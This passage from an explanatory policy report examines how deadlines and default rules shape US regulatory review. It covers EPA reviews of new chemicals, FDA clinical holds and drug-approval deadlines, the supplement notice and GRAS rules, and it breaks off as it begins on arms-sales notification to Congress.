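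EPA says, however, that it legally missed almost no deadlines. Its rules let a company voluntarily suspend the 90 days, and the agency told GAO that it had obtained a suspension in nearly every late case. The Act also lets EPA extend the period by up to 90 days for good cause, but it must then publish its reasons, which a court can review. It used that power only once between the amendment and early 2023, because of a government shutdown. A company has little to gain by refusing a suspension, since it cannot start manufacture without a finding and EPA can respond to thin evidence with a restrictive order. Merging companies sign timing agreements under similar pressure.

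EPA blames the delays mainly on a lack of staff. Each notice passes through 13 steps, in which chemists, toxicologists and engineers work out where the chemical will go, what it might harm and how much of it people will be exposed to. In June 2022 the division that does this had two human health assessors. The office above it had 305 staff and wanted 374. A reorganisation in 2020 had moved about 15 percent of the new-chemicals reviewers to other work. EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, had warned about staffing in *Lack of Planning Risks EPA’s Ability to Meet Toxic Substances Control Act* (2020).

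Companies cause some of the delay. If a company raises its planned production volume during a review, the estimates of how much of the chemical will escape into the environment change, and staff have to redo the assessment. EPA studied 94 reviews that it had to revise because information came late, and found that some went through several rounds of revision, which added months. The study included only revised reviews, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

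Requiring approval does not always create a backlog. Companies that want to use new microbes, for example to make biofuel, file a notice under the same law, with the same 90-day review period and the same default. EPA finished between 73 and 97 percent of these reviews on time each year from 2017 to 2021. But there were at most 40 notices a year, they go through a somewhat different process, and all but one ended without restrictions.

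### The low-volume exemption

A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can ask for a low-volume exemption instead. EPA has 30 days to grant or deny the request, and staff follow the same general steps as in a full review. The company must then stay within the cap. Makers of computer chips and batteries use this route heavily because they need small amounts of many specialised substances.

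Companies had filed 13,267 of these applications by June 2016. Between then and November 2024, EPA received 2,573 exemption requests, almost as many as the 2,623 full notices. From June 2016 to May 2022, it granted 1,474 exemptions, including a few for chemicals with very low release and exposure, while 1,188 chemicals got through the full premanufacture review. So most of the new chemicals that EPA allowed in those years went through the shorter exemption process.

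The low-volume exemption has the same weakness as the size threshold for mergers, because a small quantity of a very toxic chemical can do more harm than a large quantity of a mild one. But EPA still sees every low-volume chemical, while an exempt merger needs no filing. The exemption also excludes some substances by type. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) lists PFAS, a family of very long-lasting chemicals, and other toxic substances that persist and build up in living things.

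Here, too, decisions varied with the officials in charge. EPA denied 60 exemption requests in 2017 and granted 302. Over the next three years it denied four and granted 731. In 2021, after a change of administration, it denied 64 and granted 152. These counts leave out requests that companies withdrew, which may hide some refusals, but the drop in the denial rate from 17 percent to about half a percent is still very large.

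### Too slow or too lax

Industry's main complaint is that delay keeps better chemicals off the market. Its representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so each month of review prolongs exposure to the older product. The head of EPA's chemicals office agreed in 2022 that the delays had held back new chemicals and that companies sometimes design them to replace riskier ones. Of the 19 manufacturers GAO later interviewed, 16 said they had experienced delays and six said the process gave existing chemicals an advantage.

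Older chemicals do have that advantage, because they stay on sale while a new rival waits. By 2005 EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in use when reviews began. The claim that new chemicals are typically safer is harder to support, since companies file most notices without any health data. GAO did not check what the manufacturers told it, and 19 companies are too few to represent the industry.

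An environmental health group told GAO that companies could shorten the reviews by sending complete information at the start, and that EPA should not judge itself by speed because the law's purpose is thorough evaluation. Manufacturers say EPA doesn't make clear what it wants. Twelve of the 19 asked for clearer requirements, and one said Canada gives companies a more complete list of requirements.

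Other critics say that EPA's findings are rushed or weak. Complaints to a hotline led to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023). According to *IG Report Finds EPA New Chemical Review Process Badly Broken*, a statement from the whistleblower group PEER, the inspector general found that EPA had broken its own record-keeping and quality-checking requirements. As a result, EPA lacked "reasonable assurance" that its reviews were dealing with the risks. The complaints included an allegation that managers put the 90-day deadline ahead of safety. The trade magazine Chemical Processing reported that the inspector general found no evidence that employees' performance reviews used the deadline as an explicit standard.

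That does not rule out informal pressure. In a 2020 survey, after almost three years in which EPA had denied hardly any exemptions, only 33 percent of the division's staff said they could report a suspected violation without fear of reprisal. By 2023 the figure had risen to 63 percent. The timing fits the whistleblowers' account, though a staff survey cannot show that any particular finding was wrong.

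### Whether anyone's health improved

The decision records show that review changed what companies did, but not whether anyone's health improved. Wollmann could use Medicare records to link each dialysis clinic's owner to its patients' deaths. But a new solvent might reach thousands of workers in small doses and cause disease decades later, if at all, and nobody keeps records that connect the exposure to the disease. Outsiders would struggle even to start such a study, because companies claim some information as confidential in about 95 percent of notices.

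EPA could at least check whether companies obey its restrictions and whether those restrictions still make sense. It had reviewed none of its past risk requirements for new chemicals by fiscal 2021, and in 2022 it set a goal of reviewing 90 percent of them by September 2026. GAO reported in 2025 that the new-chemicals division followed none of the recommended practices for gathering evidence about its results or learning from that evidence.

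### The position in 2026

The backlog is still large. The American Chemistry Council counted 453 new chemicals under EPA review on 28 May 2026. Of these, 416 were past 90 days and 307 had waited more than a year. The council credits the agency with faster decisions on low-volume exemptions since 2025, but says reviews of full notices are making little progress.

EPA has tried to speed up its reviews of new chemicals within the existing law. In December 2024 it updated its rules, partly to make reviews more efficient, and completed 56 risk assessments, up from 32 in November. But the inspector general's 2023 recommendations on guidance, records and workload were still awaiting action in November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EPA’s FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements*.

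Changing the 90-day period or restoring deemed clearance would take an act of Congress. The council wanted lawmakers to change the programme's structure, funding and accountability before EPA's authority to charge fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Any later bill will need Democratic support, because Democrats won both houses in the November elections. *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026) calls that result a sea change.

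In August 2026 two non-governmental organisations sued over EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). Before 2016 they would probably have had little to challenge, because the agency made no formal finding on most of the chemicals it let through.

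## Drug trials and drug approvals: review against a deadline

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must wait for approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as chemical companies now do. But it may begin testing a drug on people for the first time 30 days after filing if the FDA has not objected. Until 1962, companies could also start selling a new drug if the agency did not object.

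### Thalidomide and the end of deemed clearance

Congress first made companies show the FDA evidence of safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. A company filed an application, and if the agency did not object within 60 days, the drug could go on sale. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, recalls in *Autobiographical Reflections* that on day 59 someone would prod the reviewers to make sure a letter had gone out if anything worried them. She had heard that the agency once missed the deadline and the drug went through.

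When Frances Kelsey joined the FDA in August 1960, about a dozen doctors reviewed applications, some of them half-time, because the government paid much less than private practice. A month later her supervisors gave her what they thought was an easy case, a sleeping pill called thalidomide that had sold widely in Europe since about 1957. The American company, Merrell, hoped to have it on sale by Christmas, the best season for sedatives.

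Reviewers could stop the clock by calling an application incomplete and listing what was missing. When the company sent more data, a new 60-day period began. Reviewers were expected to raise all their objections together, not save one for the next deadline. The chemist reviewing thalidomide had unanswered questions and found mistakes in the translations from German. The pharmacologist doubted that the test animals had absorbed much of the drug. Kelsey thought most of the thirty or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies.

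Early in 1961 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. Merrell's representative had seen the letter but had not mentioned it. If the drug could harm an adult's nerves within months, it might also harm a fetus exposed throughout pregnancy, so the FDA asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell had studied its use only in late pregnancy, and offered to print a warning. On 30 November 1961 the company told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug after reports of birth defects.

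Kelsey admits that she was surprised, since her objections had been largely theoretical. No FDA test revealed the danger. Doctors in Germany found it while the agency held the drug back for almost fifteen months, or about seven 60-day periods. Holding it back that long took persistence and some luck. Thalidomide was only Kelsey's second application, so she did not yet have a backlog, according to Smithsonian Magazine. A busier reviewer might have let one of the dates pass or settled for the warning label.

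The system failed worse at the testing stage, where the law did not require companies to tell the FDA about a trial in advance. The agency believed that thirty or forty doctors were testing thalidomide. In April 1962 Merrell supplied the full list of more than 1,000 doctors. The company had told many of them that the drug was about to reach the market and that they need not bother much with records. The FDA eventually learned of about seventeen affected births in the United States, and in roughly half of them the mother had taken pills obtained abroad.

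Congress unanimously passed new drug amendments in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could not sell it without approval. Dietary supplements, which the FDA also oversees, still follow a notice rule. Regulations in 1963 required companies to submit chemical and animal data before testing a drug on people, which Kelsey calls the greatest change. The thalidomide case supports the 1963 regulations more directly than the 1962 amendments, because the drug had been kept off the market under the old system of deemed clearance, though only because reviewers objected in every 60-day period.

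### Thirty days before a human trial

| | Selling a drug, 1938 to 1962 | Starting a human trial now | Selling a drug now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 60 days | 30 days | 6 or 10 months, after a 60-day check for most novel drugs |
| If the FDA is silent at the end | Company may sell | Company may start | Company waits |
| How the FDA says no | Letter calling the application incomplete | Clinical hold | Letter listing the deficiencies |
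| After the company responds | New 60-day clock, and silence still means yes | 30-day target, but silence means no | 2- or 6-month target, and silence means no |

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026), a filing for a first human trial has three main parts: animal pharmacology and toxicology, the clinical plan, and the drug's chemistry and manufacture. The FDA can stop the trial with a clinical hold, for example if the trial would put volunteers at unreasonable risk or if the filing has too little information to judge the risk. Missing data can therefore count against the company, as it has at the EPA since 2016, but the FDA has to object before day 30.

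Under a hold, the company can no longer proceed by default. It has to answer each objection and then wait until the FDA lifts the order. The agency aims to reply to 90 percent of these answers within 30 days, according to its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025.

Lapteva and Pariser (2016), in *Investigational New Drug Applications*, reviewed a year of first filings at the FDA's drug centre and found that the agency had put 125 of 1,410 on hold, or about 9 percent. That is roughly four times the share of reported mergers that draw a second request. Newer rates are harder to find, partly because the FDA leaves these reviews out of its yearly report on deadlines.

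The FDA can still impose a hold after day 30, and some of the best-documented holds came when trials were already under way. *Intrathecal Onasemnogene Abeparvovec for Sitting, Nonambulatory Patients with Spinal Muscular Atrophy* describes a trial of a gene therapy in children with a muscle-wasting disease. The FDA stopped enrolment after a separate study found damaged nerve cells in monkeys, when the high-dose group had four of its planned 24 patients. It lifted the hold in July 2021, after longer animal studies showed that the damage did not get worse and had no measurable effect on how the nerves worked. By then the last patient had finished the trial.

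Other trials end soon after a safety halt. *Palovarotene for patients with multiple hereditary exostosis* describes a trial of the drug for a disease that causes bony growths. In December 2019 the FDA halted its use in children under 14, because some children taking it for another condition had stopped growing too early. The trial ended three months later.

A hold can also stop a trial when nobody has found anything wrong with the drug. In January 2011 the FDA halted a trial of a hormone treatment for pregnant women whose waters had broken early, because inspectors had found violations at the supplier's factory. According to *17-Hydroxyprogesterone caproate to prolong pregnancy after preterm rupture of the membranes*, the researchers had extensive records showing that their samples were sterile, pure and stable, and the supplier said it had made them in a separate facility. The trial closed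 early with twelve women enrolled, too few to show whether the treatment worked.

### What makes thirty days enough

The company does most of the work before the review period starts. It spends months or years on animal studies, then reports the results in a format familiar to reviewers. EPA reviewers have 90 days but seldom get test results, so they must estimate much of what FDA reviewers can read in the filing.

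The FDA also has a specialist for each part of the filing. When Kelsey started, the chemists, pharmacologists and doctors worked in separate divisions, and the pharmacologist on the thalidomide case was in another building. She writes that the agency later put all three groups on the same floor, where they could compare problems.

Companies can find out what reviewers want by meeting them before filing. The FDA aims to schedule a typical meeting within 60 days of the request, and one about a very early product within 75. This consultation can therefore take longer than the review itself. A company that learns in a meeting that its toxicology data are inadequate can fix the problem before a hold becomes necessary. The hold rate is therefore hard to interpret, because a low rate may mean that companies fixed problems before filing, just as few merger challenges may mean good deterrence.

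Allowing a first trial is also a smaller decision than approving a drug. A first trial usually involves a few dozen volunteers, who start on low doses under medical supervision. Reviewers only have to decide whether it is reasonable to begin, and they can intervene later if the results look bad. They can still miss a serious danger. In 2006 British regulators cleared a London trial of an antibody called TGN1412, and all six volunteers who received it ended up in intensive care.

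The American system is now under pressure to move faster. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) puts the timeline for early-stage trials at about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China, and says that Australia attracts companies with a simple notification process for some trials. Abolishing the 30-day wait would close less than a fifth of the gap with China, so most of the delay must have other causes.

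*Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from HHS, the department that contains the FDA, aims to keep early trials in the United States. In June the FDA asked for comments on a pilot in which approved research institutions would check each part of a filing as the company finished it. According to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the institutions would only advise, and the 30-day review would still begin once the FDA had every part. The FDA hopes the pilot will lead to fewer holds. It would give reviewers more time with the data, which is a better way to speed up the process than shortening the review, as long as busy staff do not accept the institutions' advice without checking it.

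### Approvals just before the deadline

Requiring approval before sale created a queue of drugs awaiting review. In 1991 the FDA took 33 months on average to review a new drug, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The following year Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for reviewers, and in return the agency promised to decide most applications by a set date. By 2001 the average had fallen to 19 months. Since a 1997 revision, the target has been ten months for a standard drug and six for a priority drug, usually one that could significantly improve treatment.

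No law forces the FDA to meet these dates, and a drug stays off the market if the agency misses one. A refusal meets the deadline just as an approval does, so in principle the deadline gives reviewers no reason to approve a drug they doubt. In practice, a reviewer who still has questions in the last week must refuse the drug without a clear fault to point to, miss the date, or approve it.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested whether review deadlines affect drug safety. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they collected approval times for drugs with new active ingredients from 1950 to 2004 and looked for a change once deadlines began. They found that approvals bunched in the last weeks before the deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times.

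| Later problem | Odds for last-minute approvals, relative to others | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Company stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Based on the estimate in the first row, if companies later withdrew 2 of every 100 drugs approved at other times, they would withdraw about 10 of every 100 approved at the last minute. The intervals are wide because there were few withdrawals, so a handful of misclassified drugs could change the result a lot.

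In a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, FDA staff pointed to data errors in a study by Carpenter and his colleagues, published in the journal, that linked last-minute approvals to more safety problems. The staff reported that the association was not statistically significant in their own analysis. Carpenter and his colleagues acknowledged mistakes, reran the numbers and maintained that last-minute approvals still had more safety problems. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found the same pattern with additional measures of safety, as well as signs that deadlines cut short the discussion late in a review.

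The main alternative explanation is that reviewers finish easy drugs early and struggle with risky ones until the deadline, so drugs approved just before it would have more problems even without time pressure. One way to check is to compare them with drugs approved after the deadline, which should be at least as difficult. KFF Health News describes the 2008 result as showing more problems among drugs approved just before the deadline than among those that got extra time.

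*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) offers some support for both explanations. It followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems, but those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest. Speed by itself did not seem to be the problem, although the very fast reviews may have been the easy ones.

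Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals surge every December, at the ends of months and before holidays. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reported adverse effects, including deaths. Difficult cases are a less likely explanation, because a risky drug is not much more likely than a safe one to come up for decision in December. Of these studies, this one gives the most persuasive evidence that rushing does harm, though it concerns informal targets and not the user-fee dates.

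Other research finds that faster review does little harm, or that its benefits are larger than the harm. *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) did not find that quicker reviews led to more serious side effects. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the user-fee law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety caused the loss of no more than 56,000. The second figure leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale, but the gap is large. Both sides could be right, because patients can gain from faster review overall even if decisions are worse in the last few weeks before each deadline.

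### Reviewers paid for by companies

The fees expanded the agency's drug programme. Companies paid $329 million in the first five years and $5.3 billion from 2018 to 2022, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. In fiscal 2025, fees covered 77 percent of the $1.76 billion that the FDA spent on reviewing drugs, which took 5,153 staff-years. The EPA's new-chemicals reviewers, by contrast, were part of an office of about 300 people.

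In *Approval Times for New Drugs*, Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003) examined how much of the faster review came from the deadlines and how much from the extra staff. They concluded that staffing was what mattered, whoever paid for it. If that is right, Congress could have achieved much of the speed by paying for reviewers itself, without attaching deadlines.

Critics of the law worried that an agency that relied on company money would go easy on companies. As safeguards, the law puts the fees into a common pool, so no company pays for its own review, and lets the FDA spend them only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money. But the FDA renegotiates its review goals every five years with the industry, as well as with patients and doctors. The current agreement runs until September 2027. If the FDA kept missing its deadlines, it would be in a weak position in those talks,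 which may be why reviewers take a deadline with no legal force so seriously.

### Deadlines and staff in 2025 and 2026

Thousands of people left the FDA in 2025 through layoffs, retirements and resignations, but the agency still met most of its review deadlines. For applications received in fiscal 2024, it met all ten of its review goals, each of which required it to decide 90 percent on time. By the end of September 2025, it was meeting eight of the ten goals for fiscal 2025 applications and was behind on the other two because of one late review in each, though most of that year's reviews were not yet due. *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, by the consultancy The FDA Group, summarises a count of the 53 novel drugs approved that year, in which reviewers met nearly all their deadlines. Silverman and Pham (2026) reached the same conclusion in *It's About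 Time*.

Analysts at RBC Capital Markets were more worried. They found that the FDA missed 11 percent of its deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4 percent, according to *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* in Becker's Hospital Review. The approval rate also fell, from about 87 percent to 73 percent. A count of approved drugs misses some of this because it leaves out drugs that the FDA refused or had not yet decided on. But one quarter involves few decisions, and the later full-year figures suggest that the dip did not last.

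Staff-years for drug review rose by 152 in fiscal 2025, but the growth was in headquarters and the centre for biological products. The main drug centre lost 41 staff-years, and the office that inspects factories lost 30 of its 169. Even these figures overstate the staff at work after the cuts, because the fiscal year began before them, in October 2024, and paid leave counts as time worked. The drug centre had filled only one of four reviewer posts created to handle a growing workload.

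By November 2026 the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*. It also has no permanent head, and some analysts expect this to last for the rest of President Trump's term, as Gardner (2026) reported on 1 December in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*. Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency has quietly shelved, at least for now, a pilot that promised decisions on selected drugs in one or two months. The pilot, launched by the previous commissioner, Marty Makary, would have added to the pressure on reviewers.

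These deadline figures can't show whether reviews have become less careful, because a hurried decision still counts as on time. The first-round approval rate for standard drugs rose from 56 percent for applications filed in fiscal 2023 to 68 percent for those filed in 2024, which could reflect better applications, more lenient reviewers or chance. Staff shortages would be harder still to detect in the 30-day reviews of human trials, because a trial can begin on schedule even if nobody has examined it.

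## Dietary supplements: a notice rule with a disputed trigger

The FDA oversees supplements much as it oversaw drugs before 1962. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a company must notify the FDA at least 75 days before selling a supplement that contains a "new dietary ingredient" and include its evidence of safety. If the agency does not respond, the company can start selling when the 75 days are over.

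The FDA can object, but unlike a clinical hold on a drug trial, an objection does not by itself stop the product from being sold. To keep it off the shelves, the agency has to take enforcement action and prove that the product breaks the law. The notice still matters. Steven Tave, the head of the agency's supplement office, said in 2019 that it gave the FDA its only chance to evaluate a new ingredient before consumers took it, according to Natural Products Insider's *26 years post-DSHEA, FDA still rejects most NDI notifications*.

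The trigger is a category, "new", and companies and the FDA have argued about its meaning for three decades.

### What counts as new

An ingredient is new if nobody marketed it in the United States before 15 October 1994. *New dietary ingredients* (2023), in the U.S. Code, also exempts ingredients that people already eat in food, as long as the food "has not been chemically altered".

The EPA can settle whether an industrial chemical is new by checking its inventory, but there is no official inventory of old supplement ingredients. The Natural Products Association, a trade group, compiled its own list, using advertisements and labels from before the cutoff as evidence. In its *New Dietary Ingredient Draft Guidance*, the group asked the FDA to accept the list. According to *ISSN exercise & sports nutrition review update*, Congress also did not specify, for the food exemption, who decides whether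 an ingredient was in the food supply unaltered, or how.

The term "chemically altered" has become harder to apply as companies replace plant extraction with synthesis, fermentation and cell culture. According to Alston & Bird, the FDA was still considering in April 2026 how much manufacturing can change before an old ingredient needs a new notice.

Congress told the FDA to clarify the rules, and the agency published draft guidance in 2011. Companies objected strongly. One complaint, reported by the trade magazine Nutritional Outlook, was that every product containing a new ingredient would need its own notice, even if the ingredient's supplier had already filed one. Senators Orrin Hatch and Tom Harkin asked the FDA to withdraw the draft. The agency revised it in 2016 and finished the part on filing procedures in 2024. In October 2026 it finished the parts on identity and safety, which suggest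 25 years of documented use as a benchmark for a history of safe use (Daniells 2026, *NDI notifications*). Other sections remain unresolved.

Even "marketed" is open to dispute, as with nicotinamide mononucleotide (NMN), which companies sell as an anti-ageing supplement. A separate rule bars a substance from supplements if companies began investigating it as a drug before anyone marketed it as a supplement. The FDA accepted a notice for NMN in May 2022 and withdrew the acceptance that November, according to CIRS Group's *US FDA New Dietary Ingredient Notification Submissions in the Last 4 Years*. The Natural Products Association petitioned and then sued. In September 2025 the FDA reversed itself again because it found enough evidence of earlier supplement sales.

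The agency added that those sales need not have been lawful, according to Venable's *FDA Declares Nicotinamide Mononucleotide Is a Dietary Supplement* (2025). So a company that sold an ingredient without the required notice could have helped establish that the ingredient was eligible.

### One ingredient, two answers

Korean red ginseng is steamed and dried ginseng root. Suppose a company wants to sell capsules of a concentrated extract and asks two lawyers whether it must notify the FDA.

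| Question | Lawyer who would not file | Lawyer who would file |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone sell it before October 1994? | Yes. Shops sold ginseng products, and an old label proves it. | The label proves that shops sold ginseng. It does not prove that they sold this extract, made with this solvent at this strength. |
| Was it already in food, unaltered? | Yes. People drink ginseng tea, and extraction only concentrates what is in the root. | No. Extraction removes some compounds and concentrates others, so nobody was eating this mixture. |
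| Could the company put the extract in a food first? | Yes. Its own experts can conclude that the extract is safe in a drink. Once the drink is on sale, the extract is in the food supply. | That conclusion covers the amount in the drink. A daily capsule may contain much more. |

Neither lawyer is being unreasonable, but the company can start selling immediately if it follows the first lawyer's advice, whereas following the second's means paying for a safety file and waiting 75 days, and the FDA may well object. The company chooses which advice to follow, and the FDA may never learn that the need for notice was in doubt.

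According to the FDA's list of notices, Korea Ginseng Corporation notified the agency of a red ginseng extract in December 2017 and again in 2018, 2019 and 2020. The list doesn't include the agency's responses, but the company would have had little reason to keep filing if its first notice had succeeded.

### Notices received and notices owed

By July 2026 the FDA's list of notices had reached number 1,460, or about 47 a year since 1995. By contrast, the agency estimated in 2016 that companies launched about 5,560 supplements a year, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Supplement Industry Begins Analyzing Long-Awaited Revised NDI Draft Guidance*. By 2024 it put the number on sale at more than 100,000, up from about 4,000 in 1994, as Long (2024) reports in *FDA seeks dietary supplement listing requirement in FY25 budget proposal*.

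Most launches probably need no notice, because they combine familiar ingredients in new ways. The FDA's estimate of missing notices, quoted by Nutritional Outlook from a 2022 document, is a better measure. The agency had received about 1,200 notices and believed that companies should have filed more than 4,600 others. If so, companies filed only about one in five of the required notices.

The estimate is rough. Tave had given a figure of about 4,600 in 2019 and called it conservative, so the agency does not seem to have updated it as the market grew. But industry representatives agree that the problem is real. Steve Mister, who heads the Council for Responsible Nutrition (CRN), another trade group, said that some companies were ignoring the requirement. The missing notices do not mean that companies dropped their worst plans, as few filings might in the merger and chemical regimes, because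 these products went on sale.

When companies do file, the FDA often objects.

| Period | Notices answered | Answered without objection |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2011 | More than 612 | 162 (about a quarter) |
| Fiscal 2020 | 43 | 16 (37%) |
| Fiscal 2022 | 42 | 30 (71%) |
| Fiscal 2023 | 44 | 27 (61%) |
| July to December 2025 (only the notices numbered 1409 to 1435) | 27 | 13 (48%) |

The first row comes from CRN's *FDA Draft Guidance on New Dietary Ingredients for the Dietary Supplement Industry*, and the 2022 and 2023 figures come from Long (2023), *Most NDI notifications to FDA receive good day letter in FY23*. Even in the year with the lowest share of objections, the FDA objected to a much larger share of notices than the 9 percent of first drug trials it once put on hold.

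Many FDA objections concern paperwork more than danger. CIRS Group's *US New Dietary Ingredient (NDI) Updated* sorts the 14 failures in the last row by reason. In two cases, the substance did not qualify as a dietary ingredient. Of the other 12, the FDA faulted the description of the ingredient in ten and the evidence of safety in seven, with both problems in five. One of the five was an extract of *Amanita muscaria*, a poisonous mushroom. An unclear description is a serious flaw because reviewers cannot judge the safety of a substance they cannot identify, but it does not show that the product would have hurt anyone.

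The objection rate doesn't show whether unfiled ingredients are worse than filed ones. They could be worse if careful companies are the ones that file, but companies may also file when an ingredient is unusual and skip the notice when they feel sure it is harmless.

The FDA does read the notices it receives, and it usually answers close to the 75-day deadline. Going by the dates on its list, it answered 31 of the 33 notices filed in 2019 between day 60 and day 75. The federal government shut down for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and the six notices filed that August waited between 108 and 123 days for an answer. In three of its answers, the FDA objected that the evidence was inadequate. The companies had been free to sell for a month or more by the time they got their answers, unless they had restarted the clock by substantially amending their notices.

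### An amnesty that never opened

Failing to file a required notice makes a supplement illegal, but the FDA has rarely enforced this rule. According to CRN, by 2011 the agency had sent only one warning letter to a company for not filing. The Natural Products Association says the agency has traditionally acted on a missing notice only when it also had a safety concern.

The FDA's draft *Policy Regarding Certain New Dietary Ingredients and Dietary Supplements* (May 2022) proposed giving companies 180 days to file overdue notices. During that period, the agency would use its enforcement discretion not to pursue them for filing late. The offer covered only products already on sale on 20 May 2022, and the 180 days would start when the FDA published a final version of the policy.

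In August 2026 the policy was still a draft, so the window for late notices had never opened. The FDA had decided to finish its other guidance first, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FDA ‘enforcement discretion’ on NDIs takes back seat* (2024). Trade groups had asked the agency to do this, arguing that companies could not admit missing a notice before they knew when one was due. Pieter Cohen, a Harvard physician who studies supplements, called the draft "more smoke and mirrors".

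The amnesty might not have worked anyway. A company that came forward would be admitting that it had sold an illegal product, in exchange for protection from a penalty it was unlikely to face. Loren Israelsen, who heads a third trade group, compared the industry to drivers who know how fast they can go without being stopped, and did not expect many companies to come forward voluntarily. Bob Durkin, a former official in the FDA's supplement office, distinguished companies that are confused about the rule from those that understand it and choose not to file. Guidance could help the confused companies, but only enforcement is likely to get the others to file.

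### Deciding for oneself that an ingredient is safe

Companies also have a legal way around the notice. Since 1958, food makers have not needed FDA approval to add a substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). A company can decide for itself that a substance is GRAS and does not have to tell the agency. If it then sells the substance in a food, it can argue that the substance is now part of the food supply and can go into a supplement without a 75-day notice.

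Nobody knows how often companies do this, since the first sign may be an ingredient on a label. Many supplements rely on GRAS substances, according to JD Supra's *A New Recipe for GRAS?*, but some of those substances are ordinary foods or have been through FDA review. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, refers to thousands of chemicals already in food, but that figure is not limited to those that companies determined to be GRAS themselves. Heavy use of this route could explain the gap between launches and notices, but companies treating ingredients as old or ignoring the law could explain it equally well.

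In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. directed the FDA to explore ending self-determination, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026). The agency published a proposed rule, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), on 11 August 2026, and the public can comment until 9 December.

The proposal is narrower than the directive. Companies would still decide for themselves that a substance is safe, but with seven exceptions they would have to notify the FDA and explain why they consider it safe. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?*, they could start selling before they filed and continue during the FDA's review. For substances already on the market, companies could use a temporary, simpler process that does not require safety data at the outset, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*.

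If the FDA adopts the rule, a company that puts a new ingredient in a drink and then in a capsule would leave a record, making missing notices easier to find. The company would still not have to wait 75 days. CSPI (2026) calls the proposal an important step but objects that it has no clear means of enforcement, the same weakness that has undermined the supplement notice.

The rule would take effect 60 days after final publication, and companies would have another 18 months to comply, according to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?*. A lawsuit could delay it. The FDA had long said that mandatory notices would take too many resources, and critics say Congress never gave it the power to require them.

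### Whether old ingredients need review

The supplement industry argues that old ingredients should be exempt because people have already tested them by taking them for decades. It says that making companies prove the safety of a long-used herb would be expensive, and that small companies might drop the herb even though nobody had found a problem with it. The Natural Products Association adds that the FDA lacks the staff for the reviews it wants. At its fiscal 2023 rate of 44 answers a year, the agency would indeed need more than a century to work through 4,600 overdue notices.

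The main reply is that decades of sales are weak evidence of safety when nobody has tracked the customers. Someone would probably notice if an herb poisoned people within hours, but a small increase in liver disease among people who take many other pills would be much harder to spot. Doctors took years to connect thalidomide to birth defects, which were far more conspicuous. Long use of a tea is also little evidence that an extract is safe at many times the dose.

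In July 2026 the American College of Physicians proposed requiring approval before supplements can be sold, which the main trade groups rejected (Stern 2026, *‘Not prescription drugs’*). Approval would entirely replace the 1994 notice rule. It would also create a queue at the FDA, as happened when Congress required approval for chemicals and drugs. The agency currently answers a few dozen supplement notices a year.

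A smaller change would be to require companies to tell the FDA what they sell. By 2024 the agency had asked Congress for a mandatory product list six years in a row. A bill advanced in 2022 but failed during negotiations over FDA funding, and two of the main trade groups still disagree about the idea. Listing would let the FDA see which ingredients companies are treating as old and ask for the 1994 label, but it would not require those ingredients to go through any safety review.

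## Arms sales: notice to Congress

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires the US President to notify Congress of larger weapons sales abroad and then wait 15 or 30 days before going ahead. The Act also sets out a procedure for Congress to stop a sale, but Congress has never stopped one that way.

### The thresholds and the vote

The Act covers weapons that the government sells directly and those that American companies sell under State Department licences. *Arms Sales* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives the thresholds for notifying Congress.

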